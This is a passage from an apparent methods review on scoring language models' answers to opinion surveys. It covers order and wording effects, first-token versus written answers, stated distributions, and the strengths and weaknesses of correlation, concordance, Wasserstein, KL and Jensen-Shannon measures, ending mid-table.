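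A-bias = P(the model picks A, averaged over option orders) − 1/k

In the income example, the A-bias is 0.15 when a fifth of the probability depends on position and 0.675 when nine tenths does. All 43 models had a substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in the small ones.

The team then averaged each model's answers over all possible orders, capping the number of orders for long lists and for OpenAI's models. The base models' entropies were close to 1 regardless of the question or model size. Instruction-tuned models varied more, but their answers were generally still closer to a uniform distribution than to the census. GPT-4 was the closest to the census overall, but its answers were closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

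A model that gives nearly equal probability to every option will seem to best represent the group whose answers are most evenly spread. If it gives each of four options a probability of 0.25, its total variation distance is 0.10 from a group that splits 30, 30, 20 and 20%, and 0.30 from one that splits 5, 15, 30 and 50%. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models were closer to groups whose answers had higher entropy on the census, the Pew polls and the World Values Survey. OpinionQA had reported that base models most resembled lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic respondents. Those groups had the most evenly spread answers in their categories.

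A model has no sex or income to report, so a uniform answer to census questions may be reasonable. This reason does not apply to the opinion polls. The models are obsolete, but it is still worth calculating how close a uniform distribution is to each group's answers and checking whether the model ranks the groups differently.

### Order effects in newer models

Later results show less order bias on average, but it varies between models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models change their verdicts under pressure from users, found that being listed first raised a verdict's frequency by only 2.1 percentage points in its screening test. Changing which letter stood for which verdict had no effect. The exception was gpt-5-mini, which leaned towards the first option by 15.8 points when restating its verdict freely and towards the last by 23.3 points in a yes-no format. Using the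 bias measured in one format to correct answers in the other would have increased the error.

A larger model in the same family is not always less sensitive to order. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that swapping the order of two business models in a prompt shifted gpt-4o's ratings more visibly than gpt-4o-mini's. It also found that many ratings depended on whether they were requested separately or together. Survey items therefore need to be presented the same way throughout, either one per prompt or all in one questionnaire.

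Smaller open models still show large effects. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) put 158 gender-related items from OpinionQA to three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Order affected all three, and no single order was consistently best. The researchers also turned each option into a statement for the model to rate. Of the three models, Mistral-7B matched people best in the multiple-choice and open-ended formats and worst in the rating format, while Gemma-12B showed the reverse. The rating format partly changed the task, since a model could agree with several incompatible options. In this format, scale length mattered more than numbering direction, and two-point scales gave very different results from all the others.

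If order affects the scores, the researcher can test whether the model prefers a letter or a position by keeping the answer texts in place and moving the letters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found a preference for "A" when it was no longer the first label. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that neither telling a model the order is random nor asking it to reason first removes the bias. For hosted models that return only text, it describes permuting the options as the only workable remedy.

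### Paraphrases and typing errors

A paraphrase of the income item might be "It is the government's job to narrow the gap between rich and poor". Its meaning is close to the original's but not identical, because "job" suggests a duty, while "do more" in the original suggests a change from the present. Some of the change in the model's score may therefore be a correct response to the different meaning, and people's answers might change too. It helps to have someone check the paraphrases without seeing the model's results.

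The importance of the wording effect depends on its size compared with the differences between items. Suppose the items' underlying means have a standard deviation of 0.40, and rewording an item shifts its mean with a standard deviation of 0.20. The variances are 0.16 and 0.04, so wording accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores when each item is tested with a single wording. Averaging each item's score over five wordings reduces this share to about 5%.

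Typing errors are a cleaner test because they don't change a question's meaning. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues compared typing errors with changes known to affect human respondents. They built 2,578 pairs of questions from Pew items, collected 50 answers to each version from nine models, and counted how many answers moved to or from the relevant option. To test option order, they compared how often the model chose an option when it was at the top of the list and when it was at the bottom.

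No model reproduced the human pattern on all five biases tested, and every model's answers shifted significantly on some questions with scrambled letters or typing errors, which people read without trouble. Chat versions of Llama 2 were less sensitive than the base versions to changes that affect people, but more sensitive to the errors. Models that closely matched human opinion distributions were not more likely to react to the changes as people do. These models are old, so the test design is more useful today than the scores. If a typing error moves the mean as much as a paraphrase does, the researcher can't attribute the paraphrase's effect to meaning.

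### Why the first token and the written answer disagree

Letter scoring began with base models. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that these models followed instructions so poorly that their free completions were hard to interpret, which made ranking the options by probability the practical choice. A chat model can answer in a full sentence, and its first token may then have little to do with its answer.

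Suppose the first word of a model's reply is "My" with probability 0.90, "C" with probability 0.06 and "A" with probability 0.02. Among the letters, C has a share of 0.75. But if 80% of the replies that start with "My" continue as "My answer is A", the model chooses A with a probability of at least 0.74. The low option mass, 0.08, is a sign that the letter scores describe only the few replies that open with a letter.

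Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a model's most probable first letter differs from the choice in its written reply. They put 414 OpinionQA questions to six chat models, each in ten option orders, and labelled the written replies with a classifier that was 99% accurate on test replies. In Llama 2, the mismatch fell from 66% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 13% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Refusals explained much of the mismatch, but far from all of it. In five of the six models, the written answers also changed less than the first-letter answers when the options were reordered.

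Stricter instructions usually reduced the mismatch but did not remove it. Showing the model an example of the format could make it worse. With an example that ended in "Answer: C", the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's top letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only asked it to start with a letter.

The two measures can also agree closely. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo-7B each OpinionQA question 100 times and compared the counts with its log-probabilities. The average Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the scale to make the two distributions match, was only 0.034. Close agreement is expected when nearly every reply starts with a valid option, because sampling then draws from the same probabilities that the researcher scores. The mismatch depends on the model and the prompt,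 so a researcher has to check each combination.

A longer written answer can also differ because the model may reach a different position when it has room for conditions and arguments. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) compared models' ratings from 1 to 5 with their written paragraphs, which GPT-4.1 coded on the same scale. The two distributions were close for Qwen 2.5 72B and far apart for Llama 3.3 70B. In a small check with four human annotators and 20 scenarios, no model differed significantly from people in the rating format, but nine of eleven did in their paragraphs. The coding is also imprecise, since two people who coded 100 paragraphs chose the same point only 56% of the time, though they were almost always within one point.

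### Thirty-two million simulated answers

Ahnert and colleagues published the broadest comparison of answer formats in October 2025. They gave ten open-weight models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, descriptions of real respondents to four surveys and asked them to predict each person's answer. Three of the surveys asked about vote choice, in the US in 2016 and in Germany in 2017 and 2025. The fourth had seven Pew questions on social change, with five ordered options. The 2025 German election was useful because its results were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

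Each of eight methods ran in four versions, with the options as full text or with labels, and in the original or reversed order. The table gives the agreement across these versions as Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Method | How the researcher gets an answer | Models with 7–8 billion parameters | Models with 32–70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
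| First-token probabilities | Read the probabilities of tokens that identify an option | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| First-token restricted | The same, with all other tokens blocked | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Answer prefix | The same, after the words "My answer is" | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | The model writes one valid option in a fixed format | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Restricted reasoning | The model writes its reasoning, then one valid option | 0.48 | 0.69 |
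| Stated distribution | The model writes a probability for every option | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Open-ended classification | The model answers freely, then classifies its answer | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Open-ended distribution | The model answers freely, then writes a probability for every option | 0.45 | 0.69 |

The same large models gave far less stable answers when scored by first-token probabilities than when made to write an option (kappa 0.27 against 0.74). These kappas are based on each simulated person's most probable option, which changes more easily than a mean score, so they may overstate the instability of item means. The table also leaves out runs with more than 10% invalid answers, so its rows do not all cover the same runs.

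Restricted choice predicted individual answers better than first-token probabilities did in all four surveys. For population groups, stated distributions did better than restricted choice in three of the four surveys. They reduced the total variation distance by 0.048 for the US election, 0.108 for the 2017 German election and 0.012 for the 2025 German election. On the Pew questions they were slightly worse, by 0.005 in Wasserstein distance. The Pew survey is the only one of the four with an ordinal scale, which a mean score requires. These figures come from a regression with interactions and strictly apply only to its reference case, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with full-text options in their original order.

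Reasoning did not consistently improve the match, and open-ended methods took far more computing time. Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities to simulate respondents. But their prompt for those methods told the model to respond only with the most probable answer. A model following this instruction should put nearly all its probability on one option, even if it could estimate well how a group's answers divide. The study is therefore strong evidence that some formats are unstable, but weaker evidence about what token probabilities would show under a neutral prompt.

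### What a stated distribution measures

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had earlier found the same advantage for stated distributions. In one test, they gave models the bias of a coin and asked for a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to heads and tails were far from that bias. The models did much better when they stated the distribution or wrote a sequence of 30 flips.

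On opinions about politics, values and books, GPT-4's letter probabilities had an average total variation distance of 0.550 from the human answers. The distance was 0.363 for a uniform distribution and 0.229 for the distributions GPT-4 stated. Flattening the letter probabilities with a higher temperature reduced their distance to 0.273, so most of GPT-4's error came from putting too much probability on too few answers. The same adjustment hardly helped Llama 3 70B, whose distance fell from 0.495 to 0.469.

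A stated distribution can still be a poor guide to the model's own answers. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three open models to answer World Values Survey questions as people from particular countries. On 37% of the questions, the top answer in the stated distribution differed from the one with the highest token probability. Both top answers were about equally close to the most common human answer, so stated distributions did better because of their shape. Across six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, normalised entropy averaged 0.32 for token probabilities, 0.85 for stated distributions and 0.75 for people.

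Stated distributions are therefore somewhat too flat, which can make a model seem similar to any country whose survey answers are spread evenly. In 2025, the same three researchers reported surprisingly high similarity between models and Mongolia in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, and suggested that the models might have learned about the country indirectly. In the 2026 study, Mongolia ranked second of 66 countries and regions for OLMo-3.1-32B, a model trained on almost no Mongolian text. The researchers now attribute this to Mongolia's nearly uniform answers. When they mixed the stated distribution with the token probabilities, Mongolia fell to tenth. The mixture kept the model's own top answer on 96% of questions in their main tests, but it is unclear what the mixed percentages represent.

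Two further results limit the general rule. Raising the temperature does not necessarily bring sampled answers closer to stated ones. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them was 0.64 at a temperature of 0.2 and still 0.61 at 1.0. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that models trained on human behaviour tend to do better when they simulate individual answers than when they state a distribution. One of them, Centaur-70B, came second on simulated distributions and last on stated ones.

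### Choosing between scored and written answers

Scored probabilities have no sampling noise, and they distinguish an option at 1% from one at 0.01%, which would take thousands of replies. They also do not depend on the model's ability to describe its own tendencies or other people's opinions. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) cites a study of health questions in which token probabilities were more accurate than the probabilities models stated, especially for smaller models. The usual result for opinion surveys is the opposite, probably because the probability for a health question is the chance that one answer is right, while for a survey it is the share of people who choose each answer.

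Written answers are closer than log-probabilities to what users see. They include refusals and qualifications, and researchers can collect them even when a model's log-probabilities are unavailable. However, they introduce sampling noise, and whoever sorts the text into options can make errors. Even a written choice from a list still differs from ordinary use, as Song and colleagues showed by comparing questionnaires with everyday queries.

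If the scored probabilities pass the checks, it seems reasonable to keep them as the main measure for an item-mean correlation meant to describe the model, averaged over at least the original and reversed orders. The researcher can then collect written answers to about 100 of the items, enough to give an observed mismatch rate of 10% a standard error of three percentage points. If mismatches are common and better prompting does not fix them, the written answers should become the main measure. For predicting a population's answers, stated distributions are the better starting point, with a uniform distribution as a baseline.

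*QSTN* (2025), a framework for giving questionnaires to language models, lets researchers run several formats without writing separate software for each. It supports token probabilities, restricted choices, stated distributions and open answers. As with length corrections, the researcher should choose the main format in advance and report the correlation under the others too.

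## What the correlation leaves out, and which measures catch it

A model's mean scores can correlate perfectly with the human means and still all be wrong, because correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. The means also don't show how the answers divide among the options. Both problems are easy to check for, but in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reviewed 52 empirical papers that use language models in place of human respondents and found that 35 checked only whether the average answers matched.

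### Pearson and Spearman correlation

Let mⱼ be the model's mean score on item *j* and hⱼ the human one, and let m̄ and h̄ be their averages across all items. Pearson's correlation is

r = Σⱼ (mⱼ − m̄)(hⱼ − h̄) / √[Σⱼ (mⱼ − m̄)² × Σⱼ (hⱼ − h̄)²]

It runs from −1 to 1. Adding a constant to all the model's means raises m̄ by the same amount, so the differences in the formula stay as they were. Multiplying all the means by a positive number multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally. Therefore

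r(a + b × m, h) = r(m, h) for any *a* and any positive *b*

An invented example with five items on the scale from 1 to 4 shows what this can hide.

| Item | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.74 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.82 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.90 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.98 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.06 | 3.6 |
| Pearson correlation with people | | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.40 | 0.16 |

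Each of model A's means is 2.34 plus a fifth of the human mean, so its means correlate perfectly with the human ones. But model A leans towards agreement on all five items, while people lean towards disagreement on the first two, where their means are below the midpoint of 2.5. A researcher going by the correlation alone would choose model A, even though model B is on the same side of the midpoint as people on every item and model B's average error is less than half as large.

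The same property makes the correlation a poor guide to whose opinions a model's answers resemble. If one group is 0.5 points more favourable than another on every item, the model has the same correlation with both.

Spearman's correlation applies Pearson's formula to ranks, with tied items sharing their average rank. It is also 1.00 for model A and 0.95 for model B. Any change to a model's means that keeps the items in the same order, however uneven, leaves it the same. A third model with means of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 4.00 would have a Spearman correlation of 1.00 and a Pearson correlation of 0.71. A large gap between the two correlations usually means that the relationship is curved or that a few items dominate it, which a scatter plot will show. The weakness of Spearman's correlation is that swapping two neighbouring items lowers it by the same amount whether their means are 0.01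 or a full point apart. A difference of 0.01 is often only sampling error in the survey.

### Splitting the error into three parts

The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the model's means and the human ones, shows what went wrong. If s_m and s_h are the standard deviations of the model and human means across items (dividing by the number of items), then

mean squared error = (m̄ − h̄)² + (s_m − s_h)² + 2 × s_m × s_h × (1 − r)

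The first part is the shift, the second is the difference in spread across items, and the third is due to imperfect correlation.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Difference in spread | 0.205 | 0.001 |
| Imperfect correlation | 0.000 | 0.031 |
| Mean squared error | 0.215 | 0.032 |
| Concordance coefficient | 0.37 | 0.95 |

Model A's error comes almost entirely from too little spread. Its means cover a range of 0.32 points, while the human means cover 1.6. Model B has the right average and nearly the right spread, so its remaining error comes from not separating item 1 from item 2, or item 3 from item 4.

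The last row is the concordance coefficient of the statistician Lawrence Lin (not the Lin of the depression study), which combines all three parts in one number:

concordance = 2 × r × s_m × s_h / [s_m² + s_h² + (m̄ − h̄)²]

The concordance coefficient equals 1 only if every model mean equals its human counterpart, and its absolute value never exceeds that of Pearson's *r*. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) reports both coefficients for scores from 1 to 5. In one comparison the average Pearson correlation was 0.80 and the concordance 0.75, but in another they were 0.67 and 0.49. The paper attributes the gaps to shifted means and compressed scales. It still uses Pearson to rank methods, and uses concordance to check absolute agreement.

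Concordance can improve even when the errors grow. Suppose a model has the same average as people, a correlation of 0.5 with them, and the narrow spread of model A. Its mean squared error is 0.27 and its concordance is 0.19. Stretching its means to match the human spread raises the concordance to 0.50 but also raises the error to 0.32.

In practice, a measure of agreement can improve while the error gets worse. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict the answers of 340 Americans to two questions about vaccines. They measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which works like concordance but for individual answers. Kappa rose in 23 of 24 comparisons between prompts, but the mean squared error also rose in 8 of those 23. A report that gives a concordance coefficient should therefore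 also give the error.

Errors of shift and spread are easy to correct with some human data. For model A, multiplying each mean by 5 and subtracting 11.7 gives the human means exactly. However, this also multiplies noise by 5, so a wording change that moved one of model A's means by 0.05 would move the corrected mean by 0.25. A researcher has to fit such a correction on one set of items and test it on another.

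### Good ranking with the wrong level

Lin's depression study shows how much a shift can matter, though it ranks people rather than survey items. Lin combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 "raters". Each rater scored 189 interview transcripts on a scale from 0 to 24, where 10 or more counts as a positive screen for depression. Lin compared these scores with a questionnaire that the interviewees had filled in themselves.

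Lin measured ranking ability as the chance that a randomly chosen person with a positive screen gets a higher score than one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change the result. In their typical set-ups, Qwen2.5 7B reached 0.81 and Mistral 7B 0.80. But out of 100 people, 30 of them with a positive screen, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one.

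Raters' average overestimation of the scores explained 91% of the variation in how many people they flagged. Lin notes that this relation is partly built in, since both figures come from the same scores. Even so, the ranking measure did not detect the overestimation. Reversing which answer letter stood for the most severe symptoms has no clinical meaning, but it changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

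Correcting the threshold with the questionnaires of 40 people raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and cut disagreement between raters from 40% of people to 20%. The remaining disagreement was largely about which people to flag, which moving a threshold cannot resolve. Corrections also did not always carry over to new data. When Lin subtracted each rater's earlier average error from its scores on 86 new interviews, the median share of people flagged fell from 51% to 23%, below the 34% who had a positive screen.

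A study of learner feedback is closer to the survey problem because it compares mean scores. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, used ratings by 321 Japanese high-school students of AI-written comments on their biology answers. There were six types of comment and six rating criteria, which gave 36 mean scores on a three-point scale. The models rated the same comments, first without any information about the students and then with personality profiles drawn from the real group. These are the results for four of the six models:

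| Model | Mean absolute error, no profiles | Mean absolute error, with profiles | Spearman, no profiles | Spearman, with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.393 | 0.294 | 0.638 | 0.625 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.355 | 0.177 | 0.434 | 0.706 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.456 | 0.382 | 0.532 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.242 | 0.221 | 0.057 | 0.158 |

The profiles reduced GPT-5's error by a quarter but barely affected its correlation with the human scores, which changed by 0.013, too little to be meaningful with 36 scores. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error fell, but so did the correlation, almost to zero. Without profiles, Qwen3-VL-8B had the smallest error of all six models but could barely rank the comments. Small models in this study tended to give middling scores, which are never very far from the human mean on a three-point scale, so a low error on its own is no better a measure than a high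 correlation.

The error can also vary along the scale, so that no single shift describes it. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared next-word probabilities with the words that people supplied for 3,085 unfinished sentences. The best model tested, Pythia-2.8B, had a Pearson correlation of 0.49 with the human answers. It gave a probability of about 0.25 to words that three quarters of people had supplied, but it matched people reasonably well at both ends of the range. Rescaling the probabilities over the words people had used, much as option shares do for survey answers, did not remove the shortfall.

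### Equal means, different distributions

All the measures so far use only the mean scores, so they miss the mismatch on the income item. The means there are almost equal, at 2.79 for people and 2.78 for the model, but the shares of each answer differ widely. From "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the shares are 0.319, 0.298, 0.234 and 0.149 for people and 0.100, 0.606, 0.272 and 0.022 for the model.

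A distributional distance compares the two sets of shares directly. With s(i) for the model's share of option *i* and h(i) for the human share, total variation distance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

total variation = ½ × Σᵢ |s(i) − h(i)|

This gives the 0.35 mentioned earlier for the income item.

Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far the probability has to move. Number the options from the lowest (1) to the highest (K), and let S(k) and H(k) be the model and human shares at option *k* or lower. Then

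Wasserstein = Σₖ |S(k) − H(k)|, for k = 1 to K − 1

On the income item, the three differences S(k) − H(k) are −0.1266, −0.0886 and 0.2191. Their absolute values add up to 0.43 scale points, but their signed sum is only 0.004, which equals the difference between the human mean and the model's. The model has too few answers at both ends of the scale, and these two errors nearly cancel in the mean.

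The Wasserstein distance is therefore never smaller than the difference in means. The two are equal when one side's share of answers at or above each point on the scale is always at least as large as the other's. So the distance adds the most information beyond the means when the two distributions differ in spread or shape.

Like the mean, Wasserstein distance assumes equal steps between options. Its maximum is K − 1, so longer scales can produce larger distances. *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, like OpinionQA, rescales the distance to compare questions with different answer sets. Dividing by K − 1 turns the 0.43 into 0.14.

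Ahn and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's predictions with human answers on 133 items, all converted to a scale from 0 to 100, and found that the distributions differed in shape. The item means had a correlation of 0.774, but the skewness (lopsidedness) of the predictions had a correlation of only 0.397 with that of the human answers. To test whether the predictions' narrower spread could explain this, they squeezed the human answers to the same means and spreads as the predictions. The skewness of the squeezed answers still had a correlation of 0.754 with the original skewness, so GPT-4.1 got the shapes wrong as well as the spreads.

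### Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Two other common measures come from information theory. Kullback-Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the human and model shares:

KL(h, s) = Σᵢ h(i) × log₂[h(i) / s(i)]

The divergence is not symmetric. On the income item it is 0.59 bits in this direction and 0.45 bits with people and model swapped. It also reacts strongly to options that the model gives almost no probability. If nearly all of the model's 0.022 for "strongly disagree" moved to "agree", leaving 0.0001, the divergence would rise from 0.59 to 1.73 bits, while the total variation distance would rise only from 0.35 to 0.37. If the model's share were exactly zero, the divergence would be infinite. This is often a problem when shares come from counts of written replies, because some counts are zero, but scored probabilities are never quite zero.

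Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, q(i) = [h(i) + s(i)] / 2:

JS = ½ × KL(h, q) + ½ × KL(s, q)

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1, and it is 0.12 on the income item. Some papers instead report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.35 here. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses the distance for options without an order, but notes that the divergence is more common. The abbreviation "JSD" can stand for either, and with natural logarithms the divergence would be 0.08, so readers need the formula to interpret a published figure.

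| Measure | Value on the income item | Range | Takes the order of options into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.35 | 0 to 1 | No |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.43 scale points | 0 to 3 on a four-point scale | Yes |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.59 bits | 0 to infinity | No |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.12 bits | 0 to 1 | No |

To see why the order of the options matters, suppose 40% of people strongly agree with a statement and 20% choose each of the other three options. One model moves 20 percentage points from "strongly agree" to "agree", and another moves them to "strongly disagree". Both models have a total variation of 0.20, a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.20 bits and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.05 bits. Only the Wasserstein distance differs, at 0.20 for the first model and 0.60 for the second. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026)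 uses Wasserstein distance for this reason. Wasserstein distance has no meaning for options without an order, such as a choice between parties, and total variation is the natural substitute.

### When the distances disagree

*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour, found a correlation of 0.92 between total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence, so the choice between them hardly mattered for ranking models. Switching to a distance that accounts for the order of the answer options can matter much more. Grief-Albert and colleagues checked whether the interview replies of base models matched people's answers to Pew's economic questions better than a uniform distribution did. The base models did better in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 by total variation. They often put probability on an option next to the right one, and of these two measures,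 only Wasserstein distance treats that as a smaller error than putting it on a distant option.

A measure based on means and one based on distributions can diverge further. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 143 questions from the World Values Survey, in English, German and Czech. It scored them by the squared difference between the model's answers and a country's average answer, and by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The correlation between the two measures was 0.465 across all set-ups and countries, but it was 0.832 for Mistral and only 0.276 for LLaMA 3. The choice of measure could therefore easily decide which prompt looked best for LLaMA 3.

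Huang and Lee found that writing the prompt as a formal survey record raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with individual respondents on confidence in federal vaccine oversight, but also increased the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual answers. The other two models did not show this conflict. With the original prompt, Claude had the highest kappa of the three models on vaccine safety (0.32) but also the largest mean absolute error (0.97 on a five-point scale). It predicted that 34% of respondents would disagree, but only 4% did.

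A distance also needs a baseline, because sampling error alone makes it greater than zero. If the human distribution on the income item came from 1,000 people, the total variation distance between two random halves of that sample would typically be about 0.04. We can't expect a model to do much better than that. Differences between countries are another useful comparison. In Libovický's data, the squared difference was 0.009 between the US and the UK and 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

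### Fitting a temperature to the human answers

In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), simulated answers had only about half the spread of human ones. One way to flatten a model's shares is to fit a temperature τ:

new share of option i = s(i)^(1/τ) / Σⱼ s(j)^(1/τ)

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tried this on OpinionQA with Llama-3.2 1B, a very small model. The average Wasserstein distance was initially 0.22. Using the single temperature that worked best on a training set reduced it to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires the human answers to that question, so 0.11 is only a limit on what the method could achieve. Training the model further on human distributions worked better than the single temperature, giving 0.13 on questions it had not seen.

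Temperature cannot change how the model ranks the options by probability. On the income item, a temperature of 2 turns the model's shares into 0.18, 0.44, 0.30 and 0.08, which cuts the Wasserstein distance from 0.43 to 0.21. But "agree" is still the model's most probable answer, while people's most common answer is "strongly agree". The model's mean score also moves slightly further from the human mean of 2.79, from 2.78 to 2.71.

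A very high temperature makes all options equally likely, so the best temperature for a set of items can never do worse on those items than a uniform distribution, even if the model's answers are unrelated to the questions. Anyone who reports the distance at a fitted temperature should also report the distance for a uniform distribution, and measure both on items not used in the fitting.

### The four tests in RADIUS

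None of these distances shows directly whether the model's most probable answer is also the most common human one. Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *RADIUS*, argue that decisions often depend on exactly this. Their set of tests for each question has four parts:

- Top rank match is 1 if the model's most frequent answer is the most common human answer, or one that is statistically tied with it, and otherwise 0.
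- Rank correlation is Spearman's correlation between the popularity of the options for people and for the model, within one question.
- Total variation distance measures how far apart the shares are.
- Distribution homogeneity is a chi-square test of whether the two sets of answers could come from the same distribution.

This rank correlation differs from the item-mean correlation, which is computed across questions. Łajewska and colleagues rescale it by adding 1 and dividing by 2, so 0 means a completely reversed order and 0.5 means no correlation, although they describe 0 as no correlation.

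In tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered survey questions in the role of 1,000 people. When asked whether the US spends too much, too little or the right amount on the problems of big cities, its answers ranked the three options in the same order as the human answers. But the top option got 98% of the simulated answers and 58% of the human ones, a total variation distance of 0.41. On another question, the distance was only 0.08, yet the model's most common answer differed from the most common human answer.

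The same conflict appeared on a larger scale when they rebuilt another team's simulator, trained on World Values Survey data. Training reduced the total variation distance on 82.5% of the questions. On 45.9% of the questions where the distance fell, the simulator's top answer was still not the most common human answer.

A method that ignores the questions can even score better on distance than one that uses them. On the General Social Survey, a bell-shaped distribution over the options had a total variation distance of 0.25, compared with 0.31 to 0.38 for the simulated respondents. But the simulated respondents found the top answer on 67 to 77% of questions, while the bell-shaped distribution found it on 45%.

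Two of the four tests depend on sample size. On the income item, the human shares for the top two answers are 31.9% and 29.8%. With 1,000 respondents, their confidence intervals overlap, so the model's "agree" would count as a match, but with 10,000 they would not, and the same answer would count as a miss.

The chi-square test has a more serious problem, because its result depends on the number of simulated people, which the researcher chooses. It found a significant difference on nearly every question in the study, including the one with a distance of 0.08, where 999 simulated people gave valid answers. If 100 simulated people had answered in the same proportions, the difference would not have been significant. Option shares have no number of respondents, so the test is best left out.

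### Relations between answers

Even a model that matched the human distribution on every item could fail to reproduce how opinions go together. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for example, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for people and across repeated conversations for a model. The self-correlation distance is a single number that measures how much the two tables of correlations differ.

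The self-correlation distance was 0.64 to 0.95 between pairs of countries and about 1.1 to 2.1 between models and people. When Mistral reasoned before answering, its average answers were about as close to those of Americans as some Western countries' are to each other, with a squared difference of 0.022. But its self-correlation distance was 1.62, and its answers to different questions were more tightly linked than those of real people. LLaMA 3 was further from the American averages, at 0.059, but had a smaller self-correlation distance of 1.29. These are small, older models, and variation between a model's conversations is not the same thing as variation between people, so the comparison is only a rough one.

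*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) shows the opposite failure without a language model. It drew each answer independently from the real percentages for the respondent's party. These artificial respondents scored 0.49 on a measure of how closely answers on different topics go together, against a human reference of 1.06.

Scoring each item in a separate prompt gives one set of option shares per item, but no information about how a respondent's answers to different items are related. This matters if a researcher wants to draw simulated respondents from the shares and study how their opinions relate, though it does not affect an item-mean correlation.

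### A minimal set of measures for each use

| Question | Report | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model tend to say? | Mean score and option shares for each item | The changes caused by reordering and rewording |
| How will a population answer? | Mean absolute error of the means and Wasserstein distance, on items not used for any fitting | A uniform distribution, a simpler statistical method and two halves of the human sample |
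| Whose opinions do the answers resemble? | Wasserstein distance to each group, on the same items | The distances between the groups, and from a uniform distribution to each group |

Total variation distance replaces Wasserstein distance when the answer options have no order. If a decision depends on which answer is most popular, the share of items where the model's top answer matches the survey's also belongs in the second row.

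A study that reports an item-mean correlation for any of these purposes should also report the average and standard deviation of both sets of means. From these four numbers and *r*, a reader can calculate the mean squared error and the concordance coefficient. If the study aims to describe the model, the correlation is optional, and a large shift is a finding about the model, not necessarily a fault. For prediction, the shift and the spread matter as much as the correlation, unless the researcher has human data to correct them.

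In the third case, researchers can also check whether the model places the groups at the right distances from each other. Grief-Albert and colleagues had models answer as members of six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants, and compared the 15 distances between pairs of groups with the human ones. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the rank correlation barely changed with assistant training, from 0.61 to 0.59. But the average distance between groups went from too small, at 0.70 times the human distance, to too large, at 2.06 times.

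## How the choice of questions and the averaging shape the correlation

The item-mean correlation depends on the model, but also on which questions the researcher includes and which end of each scale gets the high numbers. Changing the questions or the direction of the scales can turn a strong positive correlation negative, even if the model's answers stay the same.

### Two topics, one coefficient

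Suppose a questionnaire asks how acceptable people find three forms of tax evasion and three kinds of public health care, all on a scale from 1 to 4. The last two columns show the same answers with the health care items coded in the opposite direction.

| Item | People | Model | People, health care reversed | Model, health care reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
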